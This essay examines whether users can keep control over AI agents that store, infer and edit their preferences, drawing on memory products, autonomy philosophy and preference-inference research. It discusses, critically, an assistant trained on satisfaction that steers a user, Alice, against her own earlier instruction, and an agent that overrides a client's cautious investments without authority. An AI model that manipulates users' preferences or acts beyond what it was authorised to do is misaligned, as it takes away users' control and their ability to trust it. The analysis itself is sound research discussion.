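# Can users keep control over an AI agent that models and edits their preferences?

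## What a preference-editing agent does, and what control over it means

A proxy agent is an AI system that decides or acts for a person using a model of what that person wants. This preference model can be a written profile, a store of remembered facts, or a set of learned numbers, and it lets the agent reorder groceries, answer a message or turn down an invitation without asking each time. By 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all kept such a model for users who had the feature switched on. The agent can also alter the model, for instance to exclude a passing impulse or to remove a bias, meaning a regular difference between what the person chooses and what somebody judges that they want. A system that talks with someone every day can also change the person. Whether the user stays in control of these changes and of the agent's actions is partly an engineering question and partly a question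 that philosophers of autonomy debated long before AI assistants existed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with the example of Alice, a user with health issues who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must then go against one of her two requests.

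In the second half of the story, the assistant ignores Alice's first request and routinely supports her in eating badly. It was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified if she had foreseen this when she made the request.

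### Three things that can change

"Editing preferences" may mean any of three events in this story. The simplest is a change to the stored record, which leaves Alice herself unchanged. After the fast-food order, the assistant could delete the line "refuse unhealthy food", or date it so that it reads as something Alice wanted last spring.

An agent can also leave the record unchanged and act on a corrected version of it. Suppose the store holds Alice's standing instruction and a long history of Friday-night burger orders. The assistant may treat the burgers as lapses, work out what Alice would choose without them, and order a salad. A correction like this is an edit meant to remove a bias, so that the agent acts on something other than what the user would have chosen unaided. Alice asked for the correction, but another user with the same burger orders and a doctor's letter in his inbox might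 get the same salad without asking, and the delivery log would look the same.

Ordinary products can store a true fact about a user and still use it badly. Mala Bhargava, a columnist for Mint, had told Gemini a few facts about herself, including that she loves Darjeeling tea. When she asked what to do about freezing feet, it suggested soaking them in the tea. She fixed the problem by deleting the fact. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's paper on how Gemini personalises its answers, lists the opposite failure, in which a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

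Soothing Alice is different because it changes what she wants by easing her worry. Any change an agent causes in the user's preferences is influence, intended or not. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline, the way her preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, because Alice's tastes would have drifted anyway, with age or after a good blood test. Steering is narrower than influence. It means moving the user's choices or preferences in a direction the user has not authorised. Soothing Alice both influences and steers her. If her assistant instead refuses her burgers for a year, as she asked, and she stops liking them, it has influenced her without steering her.

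### How one change feeds the next

The soothing assistant's effect on Alice can build over a few months. It plays down the harm in one burger and orders it. Alice worries a little less and asks for another the following week. At the next update, the system reviews her recent chats and orders and records that she likes fast food and raises no concern about it. Later orders start from this new record, which gives the assistant less reason than before to mention health.

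Every entry in the record is accurate when it is added. The final record correctly describes Alice at that time, but it presents her adaptation to the assistant as her own wish.

Asking her again does not break the loop. Carroll and colleagues show why with a second character, Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy material. Bob at first wants never to see this material, but after the exposure he always wants to see it. If the developer then retrains the system on Bob's current preferences, Bob may say he wants to stay as he is. The example is a toy model with two states of mind, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens among real users.

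The same loop can run in the direction Alice first chose. A year of refusals changes her tastes, and the update records that she likes lentils. Carroll and colleagues observe that one can retell Bob's story so that the influence looks welcome, without changing the mathematics. We therefore can't judge whether the loop is objectionable from its structure alone.

### Where the preference model comes from

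Google says Gemini's personalisation uses the user's instructions, past chats, and information from connected apps. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists much the same inputs for ChatGPT, plus stored files.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 post announcing a new memory system, ChatGPT's original "saved memories" of 2024 relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads through past chats and writes up what seems worth keeping. The 2026 version also revises memories, so once the trip is over, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This is plainly right for a trip. But a resolution like Alice's has no end date, so a process designed to keep memories current has to infer from her behaviour whether she still means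 it.

Even the older list was less the user's own work than that history suggests. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested their data under European data-protection law and then donated it. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request; ChatGPT had started the other 96% itself. The search would have missed requests worded differently, so the users' true share may be somewhat higher, but hardly enough to reverse the finding. The researchers also used a language model to classify the entries, and 52% held psychological content, meaning what the person feared, wanted, intended or believed. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions.

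Dash and colleagues also judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, which is evidence against the suspicion that the profile is mostly invention. The figure is less reassuring about the loop, because this kind of check compares a memory with the conversation behind it. "Alice enjoys fast food and is relaxed about it" would pass, because by then Alice has said so.

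Connected accounts give an assistant evidence that the user never addressed to it. Google's Personal Intelligence, launched in January 2026, draws on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search for users who opt in. Venkatachary explains that one person's mail and photos can be orders of magnitude more than the model can read at once, so a separate engine selects the pieces that seem relevant and puts them in the model's working memory. Part of the preference model is therefore rebuilt for each request, and there may be no finished document for the user to open and amend. Behaviour is also weak evidence of motive. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes how Gemini may conclude from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a parent loves golf, when in fact the parent loves a son who plays it. Venkatachary gives a similar example of heavy-metal concert tickets that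 were a birthday present for a brother.

Since August 2026, Claude has added to its memory during chats and kept the results in short topic files that the user can read, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. By default it does not store sensitive subjects such as health. This default is sensible, but it means Claude might keep Alice's rule about food and leave out the health issues behind it. Anyone who reconsiders the rule later, including Alice, would then find no reason recorded for it.

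Profiles can now also move between assistants. In March 2026, Google released a tool that imports another assistant's memory of a user into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, notes that a system, not a person, wrote the block of text in Google's demonstration, using passing remarks from months of chats. The import could present one company's inferences about Alice to another company's assistant as facts she supplied.

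According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, adherence to preferences in OpenAI's own tests rose from 55.3% for the 2025 system to 71.3% for the 2026 one. That is a large gain in a year, but the rate is still too low to trust the assistant with a dietary rule unchecked. This sort of test also measures only whether the assistant acts on a preference, not whether the assistant helped to form it.

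### Four abilities

Control over a proxy agent means being able to know about an edit, approve or refuse it, reverse it, and judge it by standards the agent has not shaped. A settings page alone does not give users this control. A tester can check each of these abilities separately.

Knowing is the simplest to test. A tester can change something in Alice's preference model, wait a week, and ask her what changed, when, and what was there before. Claude shows a notice whenever it saves a sensitive topic, for users who have allowed it to save them. ChatGPT can list sources under a reply, though OpenAI warns that they may not show every factor and that the memory summary may omit details. Some layers have no display. Kumari's *AI memory explained* quotes a software executive who says that embeddings, the strings of numbers that some systems use to personalise responses, are often invisible to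 the user. All of these displays cover only the record, which may not show that an agent has spent a year soothing the user.

Users usually consent to a kind of processing as a whole, and the system then makes individual edits without asking again. This is true both of Google's connected apps, which stay off until the user turns them on, and of Anthropic's memory, which is on by default for personal plans. A stricter test would have Alice refuse one specific edit, such as treating her Friday burgers as lapses, and then check whether a burger still arrives on Friday.

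Reversal should be judged by the assistant's behaviour. If it gets the same twenty food requests before an edit and again after the undo, its answers should match. Deleting an entry may not achieve this, because the chat in which Alice first mentioned the matter can survive the deletion. Burgers already eaten can't be undone, and neither can changes to Alice's own tastes, though the assistant can stop influencing them and somebody can give her the opposing arguments.

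At the end of the story, Alice could have all of these abilities and still lack control. Suppose she knows what the assistant did, approved each step, and could undo the edit, but doesn't because the soothing changed what she regards as a good outcome. To judge the edit, she needs a standard that doesn't come from the assistant, perhaps something she wrote down before she began using it, or her opinion after talking to her doctor without it. The assistant's own explanation isn't enough, because the assistant can also influence her through what it chooses to explain. Woodward says that Gemini will try to explain which personal information it used, and this would help the golfer's parent catch the mistake, but it carries the same risk.

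The condition excludes only standards shaped by the agent whose edit is under review. Everyone's standards are shaped by families and advertisers, and those still count, much as an auditor may hold any opinions that the audited firm did not supply. A more serious difficulty is that old standards can become outdated. If only the views Alice held before the assistant arrived may count, she can never change her mind for a good reason while she uses it. The agent would then hold her to earlier preferences that she would otherwise have outgrown. This is called lock-in, and it is also a loss of control.

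### Whose desire is it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. An assistant that orders whatever the contented Alice asks for leaves her freedom intact, but her desires may not be independent and authentic. Philosophers have offered different tests for whether desires are.

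Harry Frankfurt's 1971 test of free will is hierarchical, because people want things and also have wants about their wants. Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* gives the example of wanting a chocolate chip cookie and wishing that one did not. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you, and he considers a person's will free when the desire she acts on is the one she wants to act on. His unwilling addict fails this test. The addict takes the drug but can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own", in a passage reproduced in lecture notes from Pomona College. Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who has conflicting desires and no preference about which prevails.

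Alice's first instruction comes very close to stating a second-order volition. She foresees the craving and does not want it to decide what she eats, so an assistant that refuses the burger is carrying out her will. A wanton, who does not care which of his desires decides what he has for lunch, would have no such will for the assistant to carry out. If the assistant corrected his choice anyway, it would be applying its own standard or its maker's.

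The contented Alice also passes Frankfurt's test, because she wants fast food and is happy to want it. In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun (1999) states the general objection to the test, that appealing to higher-order desires guarantees nothing because indoctrination and manipulation can produce those desires too.

John Christman's account addresses this by starting from higher-order theories like Frankfurt's and adding the process by which the person acquired the desire (Quante 2012, *Autonomous by default*). Under the conditions quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. The absence of resistance must not result from factors that inhibit self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational. *Defending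 Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, extends the idea from desires to values and character traits, which fits Alice's case because the assistant wore down a concern rather than an appetite.

If the assistant calmed her by keeping the subject of health out of view, it probably inhibited the reflection that Christman requires, and her new ease fails his conditions. If her fears were exaggerated and the assistant told her so openly, with sound evidence, the same ease may pass. Whether she would have resisted the change depends largely on how we imagine her attending to it. She might refuse it outright if she saw the whole year in advance, but if she considered it week by week, no single reassurance may seem worth resisting. The conditions as Mele quotes them do not say which view of the process she should have.

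The accounts can also disagree in the other direction. Alice's original craving may have grown out of happy childhood Fridays, in a way she would not have resisted, but she may still not want it to determine what she does now.

The evidence a tester needs to judge a single edit, such as removing "refuse unhealthy food" from Alice's record, therefore depends on which account the tester uses. Interviewing Alice today may be enough to answer Frankfurt's question, which is whether she wants this appetite to govern what she eats. Christman's question is how the appetite came to prevail, and answering it requires a log of what the assistant told her and the earlier states of the record. Automatic memory updates destroy some of that evidence unless the provider keeps the old versions. OpenAI lists version history among the controls for saved memories on some plans and platforms.

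## Telling a user's biases from the user's preferences

Even with every version of Alice's record and a full log of what the assistant told her, a tester can't tell from these records alone whether her Friday burgers are lapses or treats. Calling them lapses means claiming that she really wants something else, which nobody can observe directly. The tester can infer what she wants from her orders only by assuming how well she pursues it.

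### Three people who skip the gym

Suppose that exercising takes 6 units of effort today and brings 8 units of benefit tomorrow. Nora has a present bias, meaning that she gives extra weight to whatever happens now, and she multiplies all later effort and benefits by 0.7. She therefore values tomorrow's benefit at 5.6, less than the 6 units of effort, and stays home. Omar has no such bias, but he gets less out of exercise and values tomorrow's benefit at 5.6, so he stays home too. An agent that sees only their gym visits can't tell them apart, and a correction that helps Nora would push Omar into exercise he doesn't want.

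Choices made a week ahead distinguish Nora from Omar. Both the effort and the benefit are then in the future, so Nora multiplies both by 0.7. She books a session because the effort (4.2) is less than the benefit (5.6). For Omar, the effort is still 6 and the benefit 5.6, so he doesn't book.

Petra's case makes this harder. She has no present bias and always values the benefit of exercise at 8, but she rates the effort at 9 on the four days out of five when she is tired, and at 2 on the fifth. A week ahead she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, so she compares the average effort of 7.6 with the benefit of 8 and books. On most mornings her preference has really changed, and staying home is the right decision for her.

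| Cost against benefit, as each person sees it | A week ahead | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 4.2 against 5.6: books | 6 against 5.6: stays home |
| Omar | 6 against 5.6: does not book | 6 against 5.6: stays home |
| Petra | 7.6 against 8: books | usually 9 against 8: stays home |

Economists have found cases like Petra's in their own data. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack for the following week, but only 20% chose it when unexpectedly allowed to revise their choice on the day. Researchers often cite this as a standard example of time inconsistency. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) describes a hypothetical population that has no bias but produces the same figures. On the day, 80% of these people prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, and 20% feel so full that they prefer the healthy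 one by 5. People who don't know in advance how they will feel choose the healthy snack, because it is better by 0.2 on average. If 38% don't know in advance and the other 62% do, about half choose the healthy snack a week ahead and 20% choose it on the day.

Changing tastes can produce a one-way pattern of switching if mild cravings are common and strong aversions are rare. This happens in the snack population, where everyone who switches goes towards the unhealthy snack. The usual objection, that changing tastes ought to push people in both directions, therefore isn't decisive. *Time Preferences*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, makes that objection using an experiment on thirsty subjects. When juice was available immediately, 60% took it over twice the amount five minutes later, but only 30% chose the smaller amount when both options were delayed by another 20 minutes. Present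 bias may still be the likelier explanation of both experiments, but the choices alone don't establish it.

The size of a bias is even harder to determine than its existence. Strack and Taubinsky consider someone who plans to split a task evenly between two dates but, when the first date arrives, does 45% of it on average. The multiplier that corresponds to Nora's 0.7 could be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on how quickly effort becomes unpleasant and what the person learned between planning and acting. These allocations roughly match the data in *Working Over Time*, where Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger reported considerably more present bias over effort than over money. According to *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), the dates on which people finish a task do not by themselves reveal their time preferences, so an agent shouldn't infer present bias just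 because a user files her tax return on the last evening.

For a broad class of preferences, Strack and Taubinsky prove that only a reversal that happens every time rules out that the person is consistent, and they know of no study that found one. Nora as described would reverse every time, but a real Nora would also have tired days. In the published version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that researchers can still identify inconsistency when people can put a price on their options. Roughly, the price has to be in something whose value to the person doesn't change between the two dates, such as money far in the future.

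An agent could use this by asking for a price at both dates. A week ahead, Petra would pay up to 0.4 for her session to go ahead. On the day, she would demand 1 to go when tired and pay up to 6 when fresh, so her average price is still 0.4. Nora would pay 2 a week ahead and demand about 0.6 on the day. A fall in the average price is therefore a sign of inconsistency, but it doesn't show whether Nora was mistaken when she booked or when she stayed home.

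### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, test whether observing more behaviour would help separate a person's biases from their preferences. They assume the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and they call this full set of behaviour the person's policy, π. They then try to split π into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. A pair (p, R) explains the policy if p(R) = π.

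Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces the person's policy π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any hypothesis about what the person wants. If an agent acts on a guess, then whatever it does, some reward function compatible with π makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists usually escape this sort of difficulty by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find three absurd pairs close to the minimum:

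- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do at each moment and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and fails every time.

A programmer can write any of these by adding a line or two to a program for the policy. No other pair can be much shorter, because any pair that explains the policy also generates it. Of the three, a proxy agent is most likely to adopt the one that treats the person as flawless. It would then conclude that every burger was exactly what Alice wanted, and it would never find anything to correct.

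A sensible explanation of a user's choices also has a counterpart that fits the same choices but assumes the opposite goal. One explanation of Alice's orders is that she wants to be healthy but gives in on Fridays. Another reverses the sign of her reward function and has the planner reverse it back before using it. In this version Alice wants to be unhealthy and is bad at it, but she places the same orders. The second explanation needs a program that is hardly any longer, so simplicity can't distinguish her goals from their opposites.

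These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, and no agreed definition of "reasonable" rules that out. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is clearly longer than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation must specify the size of every bias in every situation, for example why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The agent's problem remains even if the conjecture is false, because the sensible explanation would then at best tie with the absurd ones, and a tie doesn't tell the agent which to use.

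None of this rules out prediction, since the observer in the proof already predicts the person perfectly. An assistant could likewise predict every order Alice places without knowing which ones she would rather not have placed. An observer can also still infer preferences by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as roughly rational. People constantly make such assumptions when they judge each other, and they often agree. Economists make them too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player serving. If we assume she wants to win the game, her choices become evidence of what she believes.

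Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, a player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and have worked out the odds. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better cards. Both explanations fit the call, but knowing her reasoning would help distinguish them. An assistant that chats with its user hears some of this reasoning, but what people say is also behaviour, so using it requires an assumption about how candid and self-aware they are.

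### Building the bias into the inference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) supplies the missing assumption by listing the biases in advance. It models a person who has fixed preferences among restaurants, chooses somewhat randomly, and may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open. The person may also discount hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and may or may not foresee giving in to temptation. A program tries many combinations of these features and uses Bayes' rule to weight each by how well it predicts where the person walks.

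In one test, a person goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The number of visits suggests a preference for doughnuts. On the trip to the café, however, the person took a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop, as someone might who prefers the café but expects to give in to temptation on the shorter route. The program gave a 59% probability to a preference for the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may really have been evenly split. The judges' opinion was also the only standard for checking the program's answer, and Evans and colleagues name finding a better one as a priority. The program avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified because it considers only a short list of planners, which leaves out the absurd ones.

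An agent may infer the wrong preferences if the user's true bias isn't on its list. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurts the inference far more than the irrationality itself does. For instance, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one is out of view. A program that allows only for random error infers that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the larger one. The agent can also be wrong about which options the person had. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), this can in extreme cases push the inference towards the opposite of what the person wants. For example, Alice's late-night burgers would mislead an agent that didn't know the burger place was the only kitchen open.

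*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) gives mixed evidence on whether a better psychological model of the person would be worth the effort. An adversary can choose small errors in the model that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under further assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

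Even an AI that knows a user's bias may not be able to infer the user's preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone who discounts hyperbolically and is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit is 30. At the door, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once inside, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that observing such people's behaviour, for however long, generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to work out the best course of action. This is partly because "best" is ambiguous when the person would answer differently at the door and inside.

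*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people behave from cases where their goal is already known, instead of relying on a handwritten list of biases. This is less arbitrary, but it assumes that people pursue their own goals in the same way as the known ones. Using a language model to stand in for the user doesn't avoid the problem, because the model may copy some human biases and drop others.

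### Models of the divided user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies the idea to online platforms. It compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each item on the feed, the impulsive self makes the user continue to the next one with probability p. The forward-looking self wants to continue with probability q, and once it no longer wants to, it gains nothing from further items.

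On average, the forward-looking self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the user consumes p/(1 − p) more. If p and q are both 0.8, the forward-looking self wants 5 items and the user consumes 9. If the platform raises p to 0.9 without otherwise improving the content, consumption rises to 14. Each added item makes the forward-looking self worse off, but a platform that measures only engagement would count the increase as an improvement.

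Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That assumption alone decides that Nora's booking reflects her preference and that her staying home is a bias. The same assumption gives the wrong answer for Petra, who knew more on the morning itself than when she booked. An agent that always follows the earlier, calmer choice will sometimes overrule a user who changed her mind because she learned something.

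Their analysis is theoretical, but it suggests tests an assistant could run. A platform can insert a break and see who leaves, because a break mostly affects people who were staying only on impulse. An assistant could similarly wait ten minutes before placing Alice's order and ask whether she still wants it. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that interpreting the result requires some prior intuition about what the break does, which can't come from the data.

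Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the limits of this sort of probing in *From Observation to Intervention*. They model the user as someone who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results. A user who notices only 70% of good outcomes, choosing an option that succeeds 80% of the time, behaves exactly like a user who notices every good outcome and whose option succeeds 56% of the time. An observer can't tell the two users apart, however long it watches them.

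Confirmation bias, where a user discounts bad news about an option they already believe in, is easier to expose. The agent can make that option fail several times in a row and see whether the user keeps choosing it. This test doesn't identify users who overlook good outcomes, because they notice failures as well as anyone does. It also requires the agent to spoil the user's results on purpose, which few users would knowingly agree to.

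### Asking the user

Asking users about their preferences is gentler than sabotage. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than clicks, so they would use surveys mainly to learn where behaviour is a fair guide to preferences. If longer sessions go with lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. An assistant could ask Alice about a sample of her orders the next morning and use her answers to decide which kinds of order to treat as evidence of her preferences.

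*Learning (meta-)preferences*, a forum post on AI control, counts something as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one at some level. A prejudice that someone wishes they didn't have qualifies, but breaking a textbook rule of rationality may not. For example, a dinner guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy might take a smaller one if somebody removed the largest. This violates the rule that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on what else is on offer, but the guest has nothing to correct. Under this definition, an agent can't simply correct every bias on a psychologist's list.

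It also makes two doubtful assumptions, that people know what they endorse and that asking them doesn't change their answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values, and another study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The forum post concedes that an AI can influence the answers by choosing the questions, and suggests using data the AI could not have affected, perhaps the person's behaviour over the previous year. But if the assistant has been with Alice throughout that year, it would need older data, which may reflect views she no longer holds.

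### Preferences made up on the spot

Every method so far assumes that the user has a preference and that bias obscures it. A more radical objection is that people often construct a preference when asked for one, so there may be no fixed preference to recover. In a study by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, which Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for ordinary goods. To correct this bias, an agent would need to know what a person would have paid without any irrelevant cue. If some such cue always sets the price, that figure doesn't exist, and the agent has made up the "corrected" price.

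I think the objection is right about many prices and ratings, but not about everything a user wants. An arbitrary number may change how much someone offers for a bottle of wine, but it is unlikely to make a teetotaller drink it. Augenblick and colleagues also found very little inconsistency over time when people chose between sums of money on different dates. A proxy agent only needs an answer that stays the same when irrelevant details change, and it can check this by asking again on another day, in another order, or with a different example first.

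How stable the agent's conclusions are depends on what it tries to learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what suits them. If the agent assumes only that these people do about as well as possible in the long run, it can learn which action they most prefer in each situation, but it generally can't learn how they rank the other actions. An assistant may therefore know Alice's usual lunch quite reliably but have little basis for choosing a substitute when it is sold out.

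Estimates of a user's personal bias deserve more suspicion. Strack and Taubinsky report that stable differences between people's time preferences explain only a small fraction of the variation in how they revise their choices. If an agent calculates Nora's 0.7 from the sessions she missed last month and applies it to this month's, it may mostly be correcting for how tired she was then. If her answers change with the wording or the day, she has no settled preference for the agent to restore, so it can show her the options and let her choose.

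## Deciding who may authorise an edit

An agent that always shows its user the options never has to overrule her, but people use proxy agents largely to avoid answering every question. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance when the agent may depart from what the user would have chosen.

Suppose Ines, who is 35, has an agent managing her retirement savings. She would choose to keep 30% in stocks and the rest in bonds and cash. The agent classes this caution as a bias that will leave her poorer at 70, and raises the share in stocks to 80%. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces a broker's hypothetical figures for two portfolios like these. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the cautious portfolio and $892,000 in the bold one. The maximum loss was 14% for the cautious portfolio and 44% for the bold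 one.

Whether the agent has corrected a mistake depends on why Ines is cautious. She may be cautious only to make sure she has enough money later, in which case a better strategy would help her. Or she may care about the risk itself, and not want anyone to gamble with her savings even if the gamble succeeds. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client who learns that her adviser took an extreme risk with her pension and came out slightly ahead. The client has lost nothing she values if her caution was only a strategy, but if she cares about the risk itself, the adviser wronged her by taking it, despite the profit. Ines's past investments are consistent with either explanation, so the agent needs some authority for the edit other than its own reading of her record.

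### The user now

If the agent asks Ines today, she says no. Her refusal matters because she will have to live on this money and can explain what she wants from it. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) adds an argument from Kant's moral philosophy. In Wright's example, someone refuses a medical treatment because they fear the pain, even though they know the treatment would do them good overall. An agent built to satisfy preferences might conclude that this person "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate them into it. Wright wants an agent that first respects the refusal and then helps with the fear. Such an agent would leave Ines's savings where they are and offer to go through the figures with her.

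But she might answer differently next week. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens with moral choices. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life to be gained and past drinking. Every session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

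When people were given the same comparison again, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and less so when the advantages were balanced or there were many features to weigh at once. This suggests that one answer from Ines is enough to authorise an easy edit, but that the agent should ask twice, on different days, when the considerations are closely balanced.

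Some participants also changed how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and found that the steadiest group came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should learn from their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Their choices don't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI system would also need people's reasons. The participants were laypeople deciding about strangers over a matter of days, so the percentages may not apply to people making decisions about their own savings over decades.

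Another objection to relying on the present user is that she may not want to be consulted. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, points out that people often do not want to choose, and that an institution that makes them choose overrides that wish. An agent that asked Ines to approve every small trade would be doing this. She can avoid it by approving a class of edits once, such as any trade that keeps stocks between 25% and 35%. She keeps the authority as long as she understands how wide the class is. "Invest as you think best" might cover the move to 80%, but only if she knew when she said it that the agent might make such a move.

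### The user earlier

A person can also give an instruction now that is meant to bind them later, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. In psychiatry, such instructions are called self-binding directives. Some people with recurrent conditions such as bipolar disorder know from experience that they will refuse treatment during an episode and regret it afterwards, so they ask clinicians in advance to treat them even if they object.

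Few countries give these directives legal force. The Netherlands does, under its Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, and its rules broadly work as follows:

- **Signing.** The person must have capacity, meaning that they can understand and weigh the decision. They draw up the directive with a clinician, and it describes the signs of an episode, the treatment they want and how long it may last.
- **Triggering.** The treating team can't impose care simply because it holds the document. A court has to authorise it.
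- **Revoking.** The person can change or withdraw the directive while they have capacity. A refusal during the episode does not cancel it.

Ines could write something similar for her agent: "If the market has fallen by more than 20% and I tell you to sell everything, wait 14 days and ask me again." A published market index should trigger this instruction. If the trigger were the agent's own estimate that she was panicking, the agent could decide when to stop listening to her. She should be able to cancel the instruction at any time, but the cancellation should take effect only after 14 days, so that she can't cancel it and sell on the same evening.

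The precedent supports much less than a ban on selling. Doctors may override a patient's later refusal because someone has established that the patient currently lacks the capacity to decide. Ines has not lost capacity just because a crash frightens her. She may need the money because she has lost her job, which she could not have foreseen when she wrote the instruction. The same is true of Alice when she cancels her rule about unhealthy food. Making the earlier instruction absolute would produce lock-in, whereas a short delay gives the earlier self some influence and leaves the final decision to the later self.

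An instruction also authorises only the restraint it describes. Ines asked the agent to slow down a panicked sale, which shows that she distrusts some of her own decisions. She has not asked it to correct the others, and nothing she signed authorises the move to 80% stocks.

### The user on reflection

Ines might say she wishes she were less timid about money. This is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences, of the kind Frankfurt's test relies on.

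Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, distinguish this from two related attitudes. The first is a preference about what to want in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and would like to come to enjoy them, while someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. The second is a preference about how one's preferences change. People usually welcome a change that comes from learning or experience and object to one that somebody else engineers. An agent would therefore have to ask Ines whether she minds being cautious, whether she wants to become bolder, and whether she wants the agent to make her bolder.

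Meta-preferences are an attractive basis for authorising edits because they belong to the user but can still count against what she does today. They also tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. In Ashton and Franklin's example, passing a fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that too.

Preferences about preferences can conflict. Ines may want to be someone who isn't ruled by fear, and also someone who never gambles with money her children might need. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), people often resolve such conflicts inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how the issue is presented. People also seem to want their values to be consistent, which is a preference one level higher.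 That gives Ines a reason to settle the conflict but doesn't determine which preference should win.

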